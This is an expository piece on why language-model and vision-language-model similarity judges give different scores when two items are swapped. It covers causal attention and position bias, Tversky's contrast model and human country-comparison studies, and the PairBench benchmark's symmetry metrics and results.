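Removing position information would make the model symmetric, but it would also make "The doctor saw the lawyer" indistinguishable from "The lawyer saw the doctor". A model needs the word order within each sentence, but ordinary position numbers also encode which sentence comes first.

BERT's original training also depended on sentence order, because one of its tasks was to predict whether the second sentence followed the first in a document. In *Symmetric Regularization based BERT for Pair-wise Semantic Reasoning*, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) found that accuracy on two inference tasks fell by 0.5 and 0.4 points when they fine-tuned BERT with the sentences reversed. After they added a "previous sentence" label to the original training, the differences shrank to 0.1 points. However, they compared average accuracy, so individual answers may still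 have depended on order. The next-sentence task can't be the only cause of order dependence, because RoBERTa, a successor to BERT trained without it, changed about 4.7% of its labels when Chen and colleagues reversed the Quora pairs.

### Causal attention in generative models

Most generative language models use causal attention, in which a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. They learn by predicting the next token, so later tokens must be hidden. Causal attention therefore treats the two items in a prompt unequally, because tokens in the second can attend to the first but not vice versa.

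Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, write the attention step as

H = softmax(Q_PE K_PEᵀ / √d) ⊙ 1_causal V.

Q, K and V hold three vectors for each token, called its query, key and value. The dot product of one token's query with another's key determines how much of the second token's value the first receives. The subscript PE means the model has adjusted queries and keys for position, and d is the length of each query. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The mask, 1_causal, removes the weights on later tokens. In practice, software applies the mask before the softmax, so the remaining weights still add up to 1.

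The mask and the position adjustment are the only operations in the network that depend on a token's position. To see what they do, let a = "They cut the forecast" and b = "They lowered the outlook for spring". Suppose each word is one token, the instructions take up positions 1 to 10, and the model produces its score at position 21.

With a first:

1. The tokens of a occupy positions 11 to 14. They draw on the instructions and on one another, but would have exactly the same vectors if b were a recipe for soup.
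2. The tokens of b occupy positions 15 to 20, and "outlook" can draw on "forecast". If the score is 2 for "forecast" and 0 for "outlook" itself, and we ignore all other tokens, the softmax gives "forecast" a weight of e²/(e² + 1), or 0.88.
3. The last token draws on both sentences, with "forecast" seven positions back and "outlook" three.

With b first, "outlook" is at position 14 and "forecast" comes after it. The mask removes "forecast", so "outlook" puts all its weight on itself. Now "forecast" is the word that can draw on the other. From position 21, "forecast" is one position back and "outlook" is seven back. The model therefore computes its score from different vectors at different distances. Training may teach it to give the same score in both orders, but the equation doesn't require this.

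Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, show how much the attention mask can affect accuracy. They gave 21 generative models multiple-choice questions about a passage. Average accuracy was 69.3% when the passage came before the question and options, but 54.5% when it came after, about the same as with no passage. For BERT and similar models, whose attention runs in both directions, the gap was only 0.02 points.

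The last token can draw on everything, but Ok and Lee point out that this doesn't fix the problem, because the model computed the vectors for the options before it reached the passage. Repeating the options after the passage raised accuracy by 8.2 points. When they put the passage first but blocked the options from drawing on it, accuracy fell to 42.5%. This was lower than with the passage last, so some of the drop may come from the unfamiliar intervention itself.

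The tiny gap for BERT-type models is a difference in average accuracy, which can be close to zero even if many individual answers change when the sentences are swapped. Chen and colleagues found such changes in up to 8.5% of pairs, so these models are not symmetric. Causal attention is therefore one source of order effects, but models without it can show them too.

### Distance and the pull of early and late tokens

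Many current models encode position by rotating each query and key through an angle that depends on the token's position, so their dot product depends on the distance between the two tokens. Wang and colleagues found that this encoding generally favors nearby text, while the causal mask favors distant text.

Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, explain why the effects are opposite. If three tokens each spread their attention evenly over themselves and every token before them, the third token draws equally on all three after one layer. After two layers, it draws 61% from the first token, 28% from the second and 11% from itself, because the second and third tokens had already absorbed part of the first.

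Real models also have residual connections, which carry each token's own vector forward alongside the result of attention. If these account for half of each update, the shares become 32%, 24% and 44%, so the middle token has the least influence. Herasimchyk and colleagues found similar U-shaped profiles in real models, and their theory matched the measured influence of tokens much better than an earlier theory that left out residual connections.

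The theory does not predict which of two items will have the advantage. In Wang and colleagues' tests, models had to pick the better of two answers. The smallest Qwen 1.5 model was right 36% of the time when the better answer came first and 66% when it came second. The largest was right 87% and 76% of the time, so the advantage went to the first answer instead of the second.

Giving one slot more influence need not make similarity scores asymmetric, since a constant bonus for that slot changes the score equally in both orders. A more likely cause is that the model encodes the two items unequally. It can compare each detail of the second item with the first, but it encodes the first without access to the second.

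### Labels, wording and training

Prompts often label the items "Sentence 1" and "Sentence 2", or "Image 1" and "Image 2". Swapping the items usually leaves the labels in place, so a swap test can't show whether position or label caused the change. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) reports that, in a task with many options, models still preferred early options when the numbering ran backward, so the preference was not just for low numbers. For a pair of images, the same check takes four prompts, one for each combination of image order and label order.

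Labels can influence a score. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, had judges score one answer at a time and varied surface features, such as whether "GPT-4:" or "GPT-2:" preceded the answer. They found that these features shift a judge's internal vectors in characteristic directions, and that artificially adding such a shift reproduces the biased scores. They did not study order, so their results show only that a few words next to an item can affect its score.

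The wording can also give a comparison a direction. "How similar is image 2 to image 1?" makes image 1 the referent, in Tversky's terms, while "How similar are these images?" does not. Models may assume a direction even without such a cue. In *MM-OPERA* (2025), which tested how models associate two images, swapping the order of the images left the score unchanged in 69% of cases for GPT-4o but only 40% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The paper suggests that the Gemini models may treat the first image as context and the second as the target. Some of the score changes could be noise, because the models wrote free-form answers that another model graded.

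Training may cause such behavior. Guan and colleagues suspect that models adapt to text in a particular order, or have even seen the test examples in their original order. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) examines a related problem, the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned a fact in one direction fails when asked about it in the other.

Evidence also suggests that training concentrates position bias in particular parts of a model. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) switched off a few attention heads, the units that compute attention in parallel within each layer, in 41 judges that compared answers. This reduced position bias by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for randomly chosen heads. The causal mask applies to every head, so it can't by itself explain why a few heads affect position bias much more than others.

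Joint encoding doesn't always make a model's output depend on the order of its inputs, even when it should. *Evaluating Semantic Relation Knowledge through Bidirectional Relation Prediction from Gloss Pairs* (2026) asked models how two word meanings are related. A dog is a kind of animal, but not the reverse, so the answer should change when the two are swapped. The models tended to give the same label in both orders.

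Newer models can also reason before answering, which may reduce the effect of order. When Ok and Lee had models reason step by step, the gap between the two prompt orders fell from 14.7 to 7.5 points. The reasoning tokens come after the whole prompt, so they can draw on all of it. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that with long reasoning, performance hardly depended on where the relevant information was, while models with fewer than 32 billion parameters generally had more severe position bias. Neither study tested similarity scores, so a reasoning model still needs a swap test. Some architectures remove order dependence by design.

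### Why temperature zero does not make a score symmetric

At temperature zero, a model always picks the most probable next token, so the same prompt produces the same output each time, apart from small variations on providers' servers. Its similarity scores can still be asymmetric, because swapping a and b creates a different prompt. For example, a judge could always answer 8 when a comes first and 6 when b comes first.

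BERT's paraphrase classifiers can give a different score when the two sentences are swapped, even though they involve no sampling. Wang and colleagues ran their model judges at temperature zero, and swapping the answers still changed 10.2% to 39.2% of verdicts, depending on the model.

Setting the temperature to zero can exaggerate an order effect. Suppose a judge gives a pair an 8 with probability 0.55 and a 7 with probability 0.45, and swapping the items reverses these probabilities. The average scores over many runs are 7.55 and 7.45, a difference of 0.1. At temperature zero, the score is always 8 in one order and 7 in the other, a difference of 1.

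It can also hide an order effect. If the probability of an 8 is 0.95 in one order and 0.55 in the other, the judge answers 8 both times, even though the averages are 7.95 and 7.55. If the provider reveals the probabilities, an evaluator can compute these averages. Otherwise, the evaluator has to estimate them from repeated runs in both orders at a higher temperature. *Language Model Council* (2024) used a similar design for preference verdicts, with ten runs per order at each of three temperatures, to measure stability under repetition and under swapping separately.

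## Country comparisons by people and by language models

People also consider both items together when they judge similarity, and psychologists have argued since the 1970s about whether the order matters. In the best-known example, Tversky reported that people judge North Korea to be more similar to China than China is to North Korea. If order does affect human judgments, a prompted model whose score changes when the items are swapped might be reproducing human judgment rather than making an error.

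### The contrast model

Tversky's explanation distinguishes the subject of a comparison from its referent. In "North Korea is similar to China", North Korea is the subject and China is the referent. People usually choose the more salient item as the referent, so they say that a son resembles his father or that a portrait resembles the person. Sometimes both orders make sense but mean different things. "A man is like a tree" suggests that people have roots, while "a tree is like a man" suggests that trees have a life history.

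His contrast model represents items a and b by their sets of features, A and B:

S(a,b) = θf(A∩B) − αf(A−B) − βf(B−A).

A∩B contains the features that the items share, A−B those that only a has, and B−A those that only b has. The function f measures how salient a set of features is, and in the simplest case it counts them. The weights θ, α and β are zero or positive. Tversky assumed that people focus on the subject of a comparison, which makes α larger than β. The subject's unshared features therefore lower the score more than the referent's do.

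Suppose North Korea and China share five features, two others belong only to North Korea and six only to China. With θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the scores are

S(North Korea, China) = 5 − 0.8×2 − 0.2×6 = 2.2

S(China, North Korea) = 5 − 0.8×6 − 0.2×2 = −0.2.

The negative number has no special meaning, because the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. What matters is the difference between the two scores, which is

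S(a,b) − S(b,a) = (α − β)[f(B−A) − f(A−B)],

or 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 in the example. It disappears if either factor is zero. With α and β both at 0.5, the score is 1 in both orders. It is also 1 in both orders if the original weights apply but each country has four features that the other lacks. Asymmetry therefore requires unequal weights and unequal distinctive features. The hypothetical image judge that deducted points only for details of the first image is an extreme case of this model, with β = 0.

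If the salience of separate features simply adds up, f(A−B) equals f(A) − f(A∩B), and the model becomes

S(a,b) = (θ + α + β)f(A∩B) − αf(A) − βf(B).

This has the form of the additive similarity and bias model, with a symmetric term, a term for the first item and a term for the second. The difference between the two orders is (α − β)[f(B) − f(A)], which depends only on how salient each item is overall. North Korea has 7 features and China has 11. If a third country has 9, the asymmetry is 1.2 between North Korea and the third country and 1.2 between the third country and China, which add up to the 2.4 between North Korea and China. Asymmetries that don't add up in this way must have another cause, such as noise or features whose importance changes from one comparison to the next.

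Tversky also proposed a ratio model, which keeps the score between 0 and 1:

S(a,b) = f(A∩B) / [f(A∩B) + αf(A−B) + βf(B−A)].

With α = 1 and β = 0, the score measures containment, the share of a's features that b also has. China has 5/7, or 71%, of North Korea's features, while North Korea has 5/11, or 45%, of China's. With α = β = 1, the score measures overlap, the number of shared features divided by the number of features that either country has. This is 5/13 in either order.

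In both models, the weights can depend on how the question is worded. Tversky expected α and β to differ when people assess "the degree to which a is similar to b", because this wording makes a the subject of the comparison, and to be equal when they assess "the degree to which a and b are similar to each other".

### Ratings of 21 pairs of countries

Tversky and Gati (1978), in *Studies of Similarity*, tested the prediction with students in Israel. They chose 21 pairs in which one country was more prominent than the other, such as the United States and Mexico or Belgium and Luxembourg. One group confirmed which country was more prominent. Another group chose between two phrasings of each comparison, and for every pair, most people preferred the one with the more prominent country as the referent. Tversky reports that 66 of 69 people chose "North Korea is similar to Red China" over the reverse.

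For the main test, two groups of 77 students rated the similarity of the same 21 pairs of countries on a scale from 1 to 20. The two groups saw the countries in each pair in opposite orders. Each list had the prominent country first in about half of the pairs, so a general difference between the groups could not produce the predicted effect.

Ratings averaged 0.42 points higher when the prominent country was the referent. The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.01) but only about 2% of the scale's range. The average rating for "China is similar to North Korea" was 13.13, compared with about 14.2 for the reverse. Some pairs showed the opposite pattern. For example, Japan's similarity to the Philippines was rated 12.37, and the reverse about 11.9.

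Two groups of 23 students rated how different the countries were. As the contrast model predicts, they rated the prominent country as more different from the other country than the other was from it, by an average of 0.63 points. Tversky and Gati also asked two groups of 67 people to rate how similar the left figure was to the right one in 16 pairs of geometric figures, with the positions swapped between groups. Similarity ratings were again higher when the less salient figure was the subject. This design is close to a swap test for an image judge, except that the question explicitly made the left figure the subject.

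Tversky also found asymmetry when people did not have to interpret a sentence about similarity. In one experiment, 32 people saw two block letters flash on a screen, one after the other, and pressed a key to indicate whether they were identical. One letter, the standard, stayed the same for a block of trials while the other varied. People mistook the varying letter for the standard in 17.1% of trials when the standard contained the varying letter, as E contains F, and in 12.4% when the varying letter contained the standard.

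Tversky also reanalyzed a 1957 study in which 598 people judged whether two Morse code signals were the same. Of 555 comparisons between signals of different lengths, 336 produced more "same" answers when the shorter signal came first, and 181 when it came second. This supports order dependence but is weaker evidence for his explanation, because nothing in the task determined which signal was the subject, and he inferred it from the direction of the result.

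Tversky did not reject symmetry altogether. He wrote that it seems to hold in many contexts and is a useful approximation in many others.

### Attempts to reproduce the asymmetry

Aguilar and Medin (1999) tried to extend these results in *Asymmetries of comparison* but had trouble reproducing them. In their first experiment, 84 students rated 12 pairs of countries and 12 pairs of animals. Half of the students rated one category at a time, and the others saw the same pairs mixed with items such as toys and tools. The second experiment used 30 pairs of words, such as "zebra" and "skunk". In both experiments, each person rated a pair in only one order. The table shows the average similarity ratings on a scale from 1 to 9.

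| Comparison | Prominent item as referent | Prominent item as subject |
|---|---|---|
| Countries, one category at a time | 5.48 | 5.39 |
| Countries, mixed with other pairs | 5.48 | 5.52 |
| Animals, one category at a time | 4.88 | 4.88 |
| Animals, mixed with other pairs | 4.56 | 4.49 |
| 30 word pairs, with a list of features | 5.06 | 5.08 |
| 30 word pairs, ratings only | 4.54 | 4.60 |
| 12 word pairs, each person rating both orders | 4.22 | 3.97 |

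Only the last row shows a statistically significant difference. The country test included five of Tversky's original pairs, which also showed no asymmetry. Aguilar and Medin found no asymmetry when they specified a dimension either, as in "How similar is North Korea to China with respect to size?"

The first experiment could have missed a small effect. Relative to the scale, an asymmetry as large as Tversky and Gati's would be only 0.18 points, and each of the four conditions had about 21 people. The second experiment had 261 participants, but the items in its pairs differed less clearly in prominence. When a separate group judged which item was more prominent, 70% on average chose the same one, compared with 92% in Tversky and Gati's study. The preferred order of comparison was also barely related to which item people called more prominent.

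The feature lists make the lack of asymmetry in the ratings harder to explain. While rating similarity, people listed more distinctive features for the subject than for the referent, an average of 57.1 versus 51.1. The contrast model's focus on the subject would suggest this difference, but the difference didn't affect the ratings.

In their third experiment, Aguilar and Medin selected 12 pairs with clear differences in prominence and had each person rate both orders back to back. The ratings differed by 0.25 points in the predicted direction, about 3% of the scale's range. However, asking the same question twice with the words reversed may suggest to people that the answers should differ.

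They also repeated a 1996 experiment in which other psychologists had found a small asymmetry between familiar and unfamiliar countries, but this time the difference was less than a tenth of a point and not significant. They concluded that asymmetries in ratings are "generally quite weak and only evidenced under circumscribed conditions". The preferred phrasing and the lists of features still showed a direction, so they did not conclude that comparisons have none.

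### Whether the sentence creates the direction

Linguists offered a different explanation. *Similar, and similar concepts* (1996), by Lila Gleitman and three colleagues, argues that the word "similar" is symmetric but the sentence "a is similar to b" is not. The same apparent asymmetry occurred with 20 words that people regard as symmetric, including "equal" and "identical". Since nobody would conclude that equality itself is asymmetric, the asymmetry seems to come from the sentence.

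Listeners use a noun's position to tell which item is being located or described and which is the reference point. A bicycle can be next to a building, but "the building is next to the bicycle" sounds odd, although the distance is the same. *Symmetry and Symmetrical Predicates* (Gleitman and Partee, 2020) quotes people who were asked when they would say that a garage is next to a bicycle. One imagined parking the bicycle and returning to find that somebody had built a garage beside it.

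In another of the 1996 experiments, people read "The zup is similar to the rif" and decided which of the two was more important, famous, old or big. They tended to choose the rif. Neither word had a meaning, so these impressions had to come from the words' positions in the sentence. Tversky's explanation relies on the items already differing in salience, but here the sentence created the difference.

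The direction of the comparison disappears when both items have the same grammatical role, as in "North Korea and China are similar". In *Real-time processing of symmetrical predicates*, Vurgun, Yun and colleagues (2024) tracked people's eyes as they sorted spoken sentences into folders with a symmetric or asymmetric icon. The grammar of a sentence led listeners toward a symmetric or asymmetric interpretation before the sentence was over.

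The contrast model also predicts symmetry for "a and b are similar", so this doesn't refute it. Tversky and Gleitman disagree about why "a is similar to b" has a direction. Tversky holds that people give the subject's distinctive features more weight and so perceive less similarity when the subject is the more salient item. Gleitman and her colleagues hold that similarity itself stays symmetric and that the sentence adds information about which item is the reference point.

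In *Reference-point Reasoning and Comparison Asymmetries*, Bowdle and Medin (2001) found a way to distinguish the two accounts by asking about difference. If people choose the phrasing that makes a statement most strongly true, the contrast model implies that they should prefer "North Korea is similar to China" but "China is different from North Korea". If they instead want the better reference point to come second, they should put China second in both sentences.

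Forty students compared the two phrasings of each of 32 statements on a scale from 1 to 6. Higher numbers meant a stronger preference for putting the prominent item second, and 3.5 was neutral. The average was 4.77 for similarity and 4.03 for difference, so the students preferred the prominent item second in both cases. The result supports the reference-point account of how people phrase comparisons, though the test relies on the assumption that they would otherwise maximize the stated similarity or difference.

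Bowdle and Medin's account still allows ratings to be asymmetric. They suggest that people may adjust their idea of the less prominent item to fit the reference point, which makes the two seem more alike. The items' features would then change during the comparison, whereas in the contrast model only the weights on the features differ.

A shift in features can also explain order effects when no sentence makes one item the subject. In the analogy experiment by Chen and colleagues, reversing the order of "angry : smile" and "exhausted : run" cut the average rating by about half. Participants saw one word pair, thought about its relation, and saw the other pair after a 0.6-second delay, so the first pair could influence which relation they looked for in the second.

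Another example paired "hairdresser : comb" with "pitcher : baseball". The average was 6.10 with the hairdresser first and 4.84 with the pitcher first. Chen and colleagues suggest that people who started with the hairdresser thought of someone handling an object, which also fits a pitcher and a baseball. People who started with the pitcher may have thought of a role in a sport, which doesn't fit a hairdresser and a comb.

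These large gaps are not typical, since order made no significant difference in most comparisons. But they are much larger than the average asymmetry for countries, and the sentence-frame argument doesn't explain them. They also suggest a parallel with causal attention, in which a model encodes the first item without access to the second, though it is unknown whether the two effects have anything in common.

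### The country pairs as prompts

Researchers now collect similarity ratings from language models much as they do from people. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes how they arrange the ratings in a table and convert it into a map that places similar items close together. Maps based on GPT-4's ratings of colors and consonants reproduced patterns found in human judgments. A map has only one distance between two points, so it can't show whether the ratings depended on the order of the two items.

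Uprety, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Context Effects in Similarity Judgements in Large Language Models*, looked for that dependence by giving Tversky and Gati's 21 country pairs to eight models. These were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral 7B, three versions of Llama 2 and two of Llama 3. They ran each model at four temperatures, from 0.001 to 1.5, and asked for a score from 0 to 20 with three wordings:

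- "assess the degree to which a is similar to b", the closest to the original study
- "is a similar to b?"
- "how similar are a and b?"

This gave 8 × 4 × 3 = 96 settings. A one-sided paired t-test for each setting tested whether scores across the 21 pairs were higher when the less prominent country came first, as they were in the human data.

In a second experiment, Uprety and colleagues put both orders in the same prompt and asked for two scores. They assumed that people who saw both orders would give identical ratings, and therefore counted a setting as human-like only if it met two conditions. The scores had to show the human asymmetry in separate prompts, and there had to be no significant difference when both orders were in one prompt. Their text reports nine such settings, but their table lists only eight:

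| Model | Temperature | Wording | p-value, separate prompts | Both orders in one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 1.0 | "how similar are a and b?" | 0.024 | p = 0.859 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.5 | "how similar are a and b?" | 0.046 | p = 0.391 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.001 | "is a similar to b?" | 0.022 | identical scores |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.5 | "is a similar to b?" | 0.018 | identical scores |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5 | "the degree to which a is similar to b" | 0.036 | p = 0.773 |
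| Llama 2 13B | 1.5 | "the degree to which a is similar to b" | 0.034 | p = 0.848 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.5 | "how similar are a and b?" | 0.017 | p = 0.051 |
| GPT-4 | 0.5 | "the degree to which a is similar to b" | 0.035 | identical scores |

The evidence for a human-like effect is weak. If order made no difference to any model, about 5 of 96 tests would still be significant at the 5% level. If the tests were independent, eight or more would be significant about 11% of the time. The tests are not independent, because the same model with the same wording is likely to give similar scores at nearby temperatures, which makes clusters of chance results more likely. A standard correction for running 96 tests would require a p-value below about 0.0005, and the smallest in the table is 0.017.

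The count may leave out settings that showed the asymmetry in separate prompts but failed the second condition. Uprety and colleagues don't report how many there were. Their one-sided test also could not detect an effect in the opposite direction, so a model could consistently give higher similarity scores when the prominent country came first and still count as showing no effect.

The pattern in the table doesn't look much like the human effect either. GPT-4 appears at only one of its four temperatures with the original wording, and not at all with the other two wordings. Three of the eight settings used "how similar are a and b?", for which both Tversky and his linguistic critics would predict symmetry. Models may respond to order even when the wording is neutral, or these three results may be due to chance.

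The plots show that all eight models often gave different scores for the two orders. But Uprety and colleagues do not describe running the same prompt more than once, so we cannot tell how much of the difference was random variation between runs, especially at temperatures of 1.0 and 1.5. They acknowledge that most settings showed no significant asymmetry, but still describe GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B as aligned with human judgments on this task.

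GPT-4 and both Llama 3 models gave identical scores whenever a single prompt contained both orders of a pair. This is limited evidence that their judgments are symmetric, because a model that has already written a score for one order can copy it for the other. People might not give identical scores in the same situation. In Aguilar and Medin's study, ratings were asymmetric only when each person rated both orders in succession, and just three people in the similarity condition gave the same ratings in both directions.

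All eight models are now old, and there appears to be no published replication with models from 2025 or 2026. A new study would need repeated runs and two-sided tests. It should also include less familiar items, since a model's training data may include discussions of Tversky's country examples.

### Information or artifact

An asymmetry can be informative when the question has a direction. Tversky and Gati give the example of a toy train, which is quite similar to a real train because the real train has most of the toy's features. The real train is less similar to the toy, which lacks many of the real train's features. A single number for both directions would hide that one item is a simplified version of the other. The same applies to a summary and its source article, or a cropped photograph and the original.

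Doumbouya, Jurafsky and Manning built the contrast model into a neural network in *Tversky Neural Networks* (2025). Their layer treats an item as having a feature if the dot product of the item's vector and the feature's vector is positive. It learns the features and the weights θ, α and β during training, so it can learn a directional similarity if one is useful, as some other embedding-based measures can.

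They used it to replace the last layer of an image classifier that identified bird species. Accuracy rose from 36.0% to 44.9% when they trained only that layer, but only from 83.6% to 83.7% when they trained the whole network. The larger gain may not come from asymmetry, because the new layer can also represent nonlinear patterns that the original layer can't.

The case for treating an asymmetry as an artifact is stronger when the question has no direction. Uprety and colleagues give the example of a shopping assistant that compares two phones. Two customers who ask about the same phones in opposite orders should get the same answer. Uprety and colleagues suggest that human-like order effects might be desirable in other applications, such as dating or mental health support, but they don't test this. The effect is so small and unreliable in human ratings that there is little reason to build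 it into a model.

When a judge compares two images, an evaluator can separate the two explanations by varying which image is the subject of the question independently of which comes first. This takes four prompts, which combine each order of images a and b with each of two questions: "How similar is image 1 to image 2?" and "How similar is image 2 to image 1?" If the score is 8 whenever a is the subject and 6 whenever b is, regardless of which comes first, the judge is responding to the direction of the question. If the score is 8 whenever a comes first and 6 whenever b does, regardless of the question, the judge is responding to the order of the images.

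## PairBench: image similarity scores with the images swapped

The country prompts had no correct answers, and their wording sometimes made one country the subject of the comparison. PairBench, which Feizi and colleagues built to test VLMs as similarity judges, largely avoids both problems. Its prompts use wording that treats both images alike, such as "the similarity of these images", so swapping them doesn't change the question. Most pairs consist of a photograph and either an altered copy or an unrelated image, so the designers could decide in advance what score each pair should get.

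### Pairs with known answers

Feizi and colleagues took 500 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and 500 from ImageNet, a collection sorted by the object shown. For each photograph, they made three types of pairs:

- An identical pair contains the photograph and a copy at 95% of its size.
- A transformed pair contains the photograph and a copy with altered colors, rotation, blur, a shifted perspective or elastic warping.
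- An irrelevant pair contains the photograph and a transformed version of a different, randomly chosen one.

PairBench also uses 826 captioned photographs from WhatsUp, a dataset about the spatial arrangement of two objects. For these photographs, the transformed image shows the objects in a different arrangement, sometimes with one of the five distortions as well. In a separate test, the judge compares an image with a caption, which may be correct, give the wrong arrangement or belong to another image. The benchmark has about 70,000 comparisons in total.

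Each prompt tells the judge to be either "sensitive" or "invariant" to the transformation. A judge that is invariant to rotation should ignore the fact that one photograph is on its side, while a sensitive judge should lower the score. The intended scores are:

| Pair | "Sensitive" instruction | "Invariant" instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 10 | 10 |
| Transformed | 8 | 10 |
| Irrelevant | 1 | 1 |

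Feizi and colleagues wrote five prompt templates with the same meaning and picked one at random for each pair, so that the results wouldn't depend on one choice of words. All five require a score on one line and a reason on the next. Since the score comes first, writing the reason can't affect it.

The judge scores every pair in both orders. In the original order, the unaltered photograph always comes first.

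### Four ways to grade a judge

Feizi and colleagues measure symmetry with ε-RelaxSym, the share of pairs whose two scores differ by at most ε. A pair counts as a failure if either answer is unreadable by the script or outside the range from 1 to 10. The table applies this rule to five invented pairs.

| Pair | Score, a first | Score, b first | Passes at ε = 0 | Passes at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
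| 1 | 10 | 10 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 8 | 7 | no | yes |
| 4 | 8 | 3 | no | no |
| 5 | 1 | unreadable | no | no |

The result is 2/5, or 40%, at ε = 0 and 3/5, or 60%, at ε = 1. Leaving out the unreadable answer would raise these figures to 50% and 75%, so a low result can reflect poor formatting as well as order dependence. The metric also doesn't measure the size of a failure, so Pair 4 would count the same if its second score were 6 instead of 3.

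The main metric for accuracy, MMScore, is the normalized mutual information between the judge's scores and the intended ones. It measures how well one set of scores can be predicted from the other, from 0 to 100%. A judge that always gave 9 to identical pairs, 7 to transformed pairs and 2 to irrelevant pairs would get 100% under the "sensitive" instruction, because each of its scores corresponds to one intended score. A judge that gave them 2, 5 and 9 would also get 100%, even though its scale is backward. MMScore includes the scores from both orders, so large order effects lower it too.

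Smoothness is the entropy of the judge's scores, which is higher when the judge uses many different scores about equally often. It doesn't measure accuracy. A perfect judge would use just three scores under the "sensitive" instruction and two under the "invariant" one, so a judge's scores can be smoother than the correct ones. Feizi and colleagues treat smoothness as something a user may or may not want.

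Controllability compares the MMScores under the two instructions, M₁ and M₂, using the formula

|M₁ − M₂| / √(M₁M₂).

This is 0 when the judge does equally well under both instructions. The reported percentages appear to be 100% minus this value, since the paper treats higher figures as better. A judge can get a fairly high percentage while ignoring the instruction. Suppose a judge always gives 10, 8 and 1 to the three types of pairs. Its MMScore is 100% under the "sensitive" instruction and about 73% under the "invariant" one, if the three types are equally common and the normalization uses the average of the two entropies. Its controllability would then be 69%, which is within the range of the results below.

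### Results for the models of 2024

Feizi and colleagues tested 23 models and published averages for ten of the best:

| Model | Symmetry at ε = 1 | MMScore | Smoothness | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 95.21% | 55.05% | 1.42 | 70.42% |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 93.19% | 56.55% | 1.34 | 74.54% |
| GPT-4o-1120 | 91.53% | 53.95% | 1.54 | 72.77% |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 90.13% | 29.65% | 0.64 | 59.18% |
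| GPT-4o-mini-0718 | 89.07% | 48.28% | 1.59 | 85.48% |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 88.72% | 52.60% | 1.17 | 88.09% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 84.45% | 42.27% | 1.63 | 87.63% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 75.07% | 30.88% | 1.44 | 85.34% |
| Pixtral-12B | 74.85% | 35.77% | 1.67 | 75.23% |
| InternVL2-8B | 74.63% | 48.13% | 1.32 | 82.27% |

The three least symmetric models failed on about a quarter of the pairs, even with a tolerance of one point. No model was best on all four metrics. Larger versions of a model were generally more symmetric, but size can't explain the gap of more than 20 points between InternVL2-8B and its successor, which has about the same number of parameters.

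Feizi and colleagues also varied the tolerance ε. The share of passing pairs cannot fall as ε grows, and at ε = 0 the two scores must match exactly, a test most models failed. A judge whose score always dropped by one point after a swap would get 0% at ε = 0 and 100% at ε = 1. Whether one point matters depends on how the scores are used. The intended scores of an identical pair and a transformed pair differ by only two points, so a one-point change can move a pair across a cutoff.

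Some of the failures were much larger. Feizi and colleagues showed Gemini-1.5-Pro a photograph of a sandwich and a copy with a strong purple tint, with instructions to ignore changes in color. The model gave a 10 when the original came first, and identified the same sandwich in both images. It gave a 1 when the tinted copy came first, and described the copy as a mold, perhaps for dental work. GPT-4o-1120 gave the same pair an 8 and a 3.

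Causal attention could explain this, since a tinted sandwich is easier to recognize after the untinted one. But this is a guess, because a model's stated reason may not describe how it reached its score. Two of the paper's six examples also show the opposite pattern. When told to be sensitive to blur, Qwen2-VL-7B gave a photograph and its blurred copy a 6 with the sharp image first and a 9 with the blurred image first.

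The original order always starts with the unaltered photograph, so the average signed difference between the scores in the two orders would show whether judges tend to give lower scores when the altered image comes first. ε-RelaxSym can't show this because it uses only the absolute difference.

### When high symmetry is misleading

A judge that gives every pair a score of 7 is perfectly symmetric at any ε, but its scores contain no information. Its MMScore and smoothness would both be zero. Phi-3.5-vision has a milder form of this problem. It was about as symmetric as GPT-4o-1120, but its MMScore was only 29.65% and its smoothness was the lowest in the table. It did especially badly on the spatial arrangements in WhatsUp, where its MMScore for image pairs averaged about 20%, compared with 43% on COCO and ImageNet.

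A judge that uses only a few different scores can pass the symmetry test more easily. If it picked a score from 1 to 10 at random each time, it would be within one point of its previous answer 28% of the time. If it picked 7 or 8 at random, it would pass every time. Symmetry results are therefore hard to interpret without some measure of how much the scores vary and whether they are right.

Easy pairs can also raise the average. In the COCO and ImageNet parts of the benchmark, only a third of the pairs are transformed. The rest are near-copies or unrelated images, for which the right score should be obvious. If all of a judge's failures were on transformed pairs, an overall result of 92% would mean only 76% of those pairs passed. Some failures do occur on other pairs, since InternVL2.5-8B scored an unrelated pair, parrots and a spider web, 7 in one order and 1 in the other. An evaluator who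 cares about borderline pairs should still compute symmetry for them separately.

A different problem affects the comparisons between images and captions. Phi-3.5-vision, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and the InternVL models appeared fully symmetric on these only because their prompt format requires the image to come first, so both "orders" were the same prompt. This has a small effect on the overall averages, because only two of the 24 equally weighted subsets contain captions. Without those two, Phi-3.5-vision's symmetry would be about 89.2% instead of 90.1%, and InternVL2-8B's would be 72.3% instead of 74.6%.

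This accident may also have produced a baseline for noise between repeated queries. If the script sent each of these prompts twice, the full agreement means that repeating a prompt never changed its score by more than one point. The same models' failures on image pairs would then be mostly due to the order of the images.

The two GPT-4o models in the table had low symmetry on captions, but the prompts may be part of the reason. All five caption templates mention a scale from 0 to 10, and four of them define 0 as the score for a text and image with nothing in common, but the required answer format gives a range from 1 to 10. The scoring rule treats any number outside that range as invalid. A judge that gave an unrelated caption a 0 in both orders, as instructed, would therefore fail the symmetry test.

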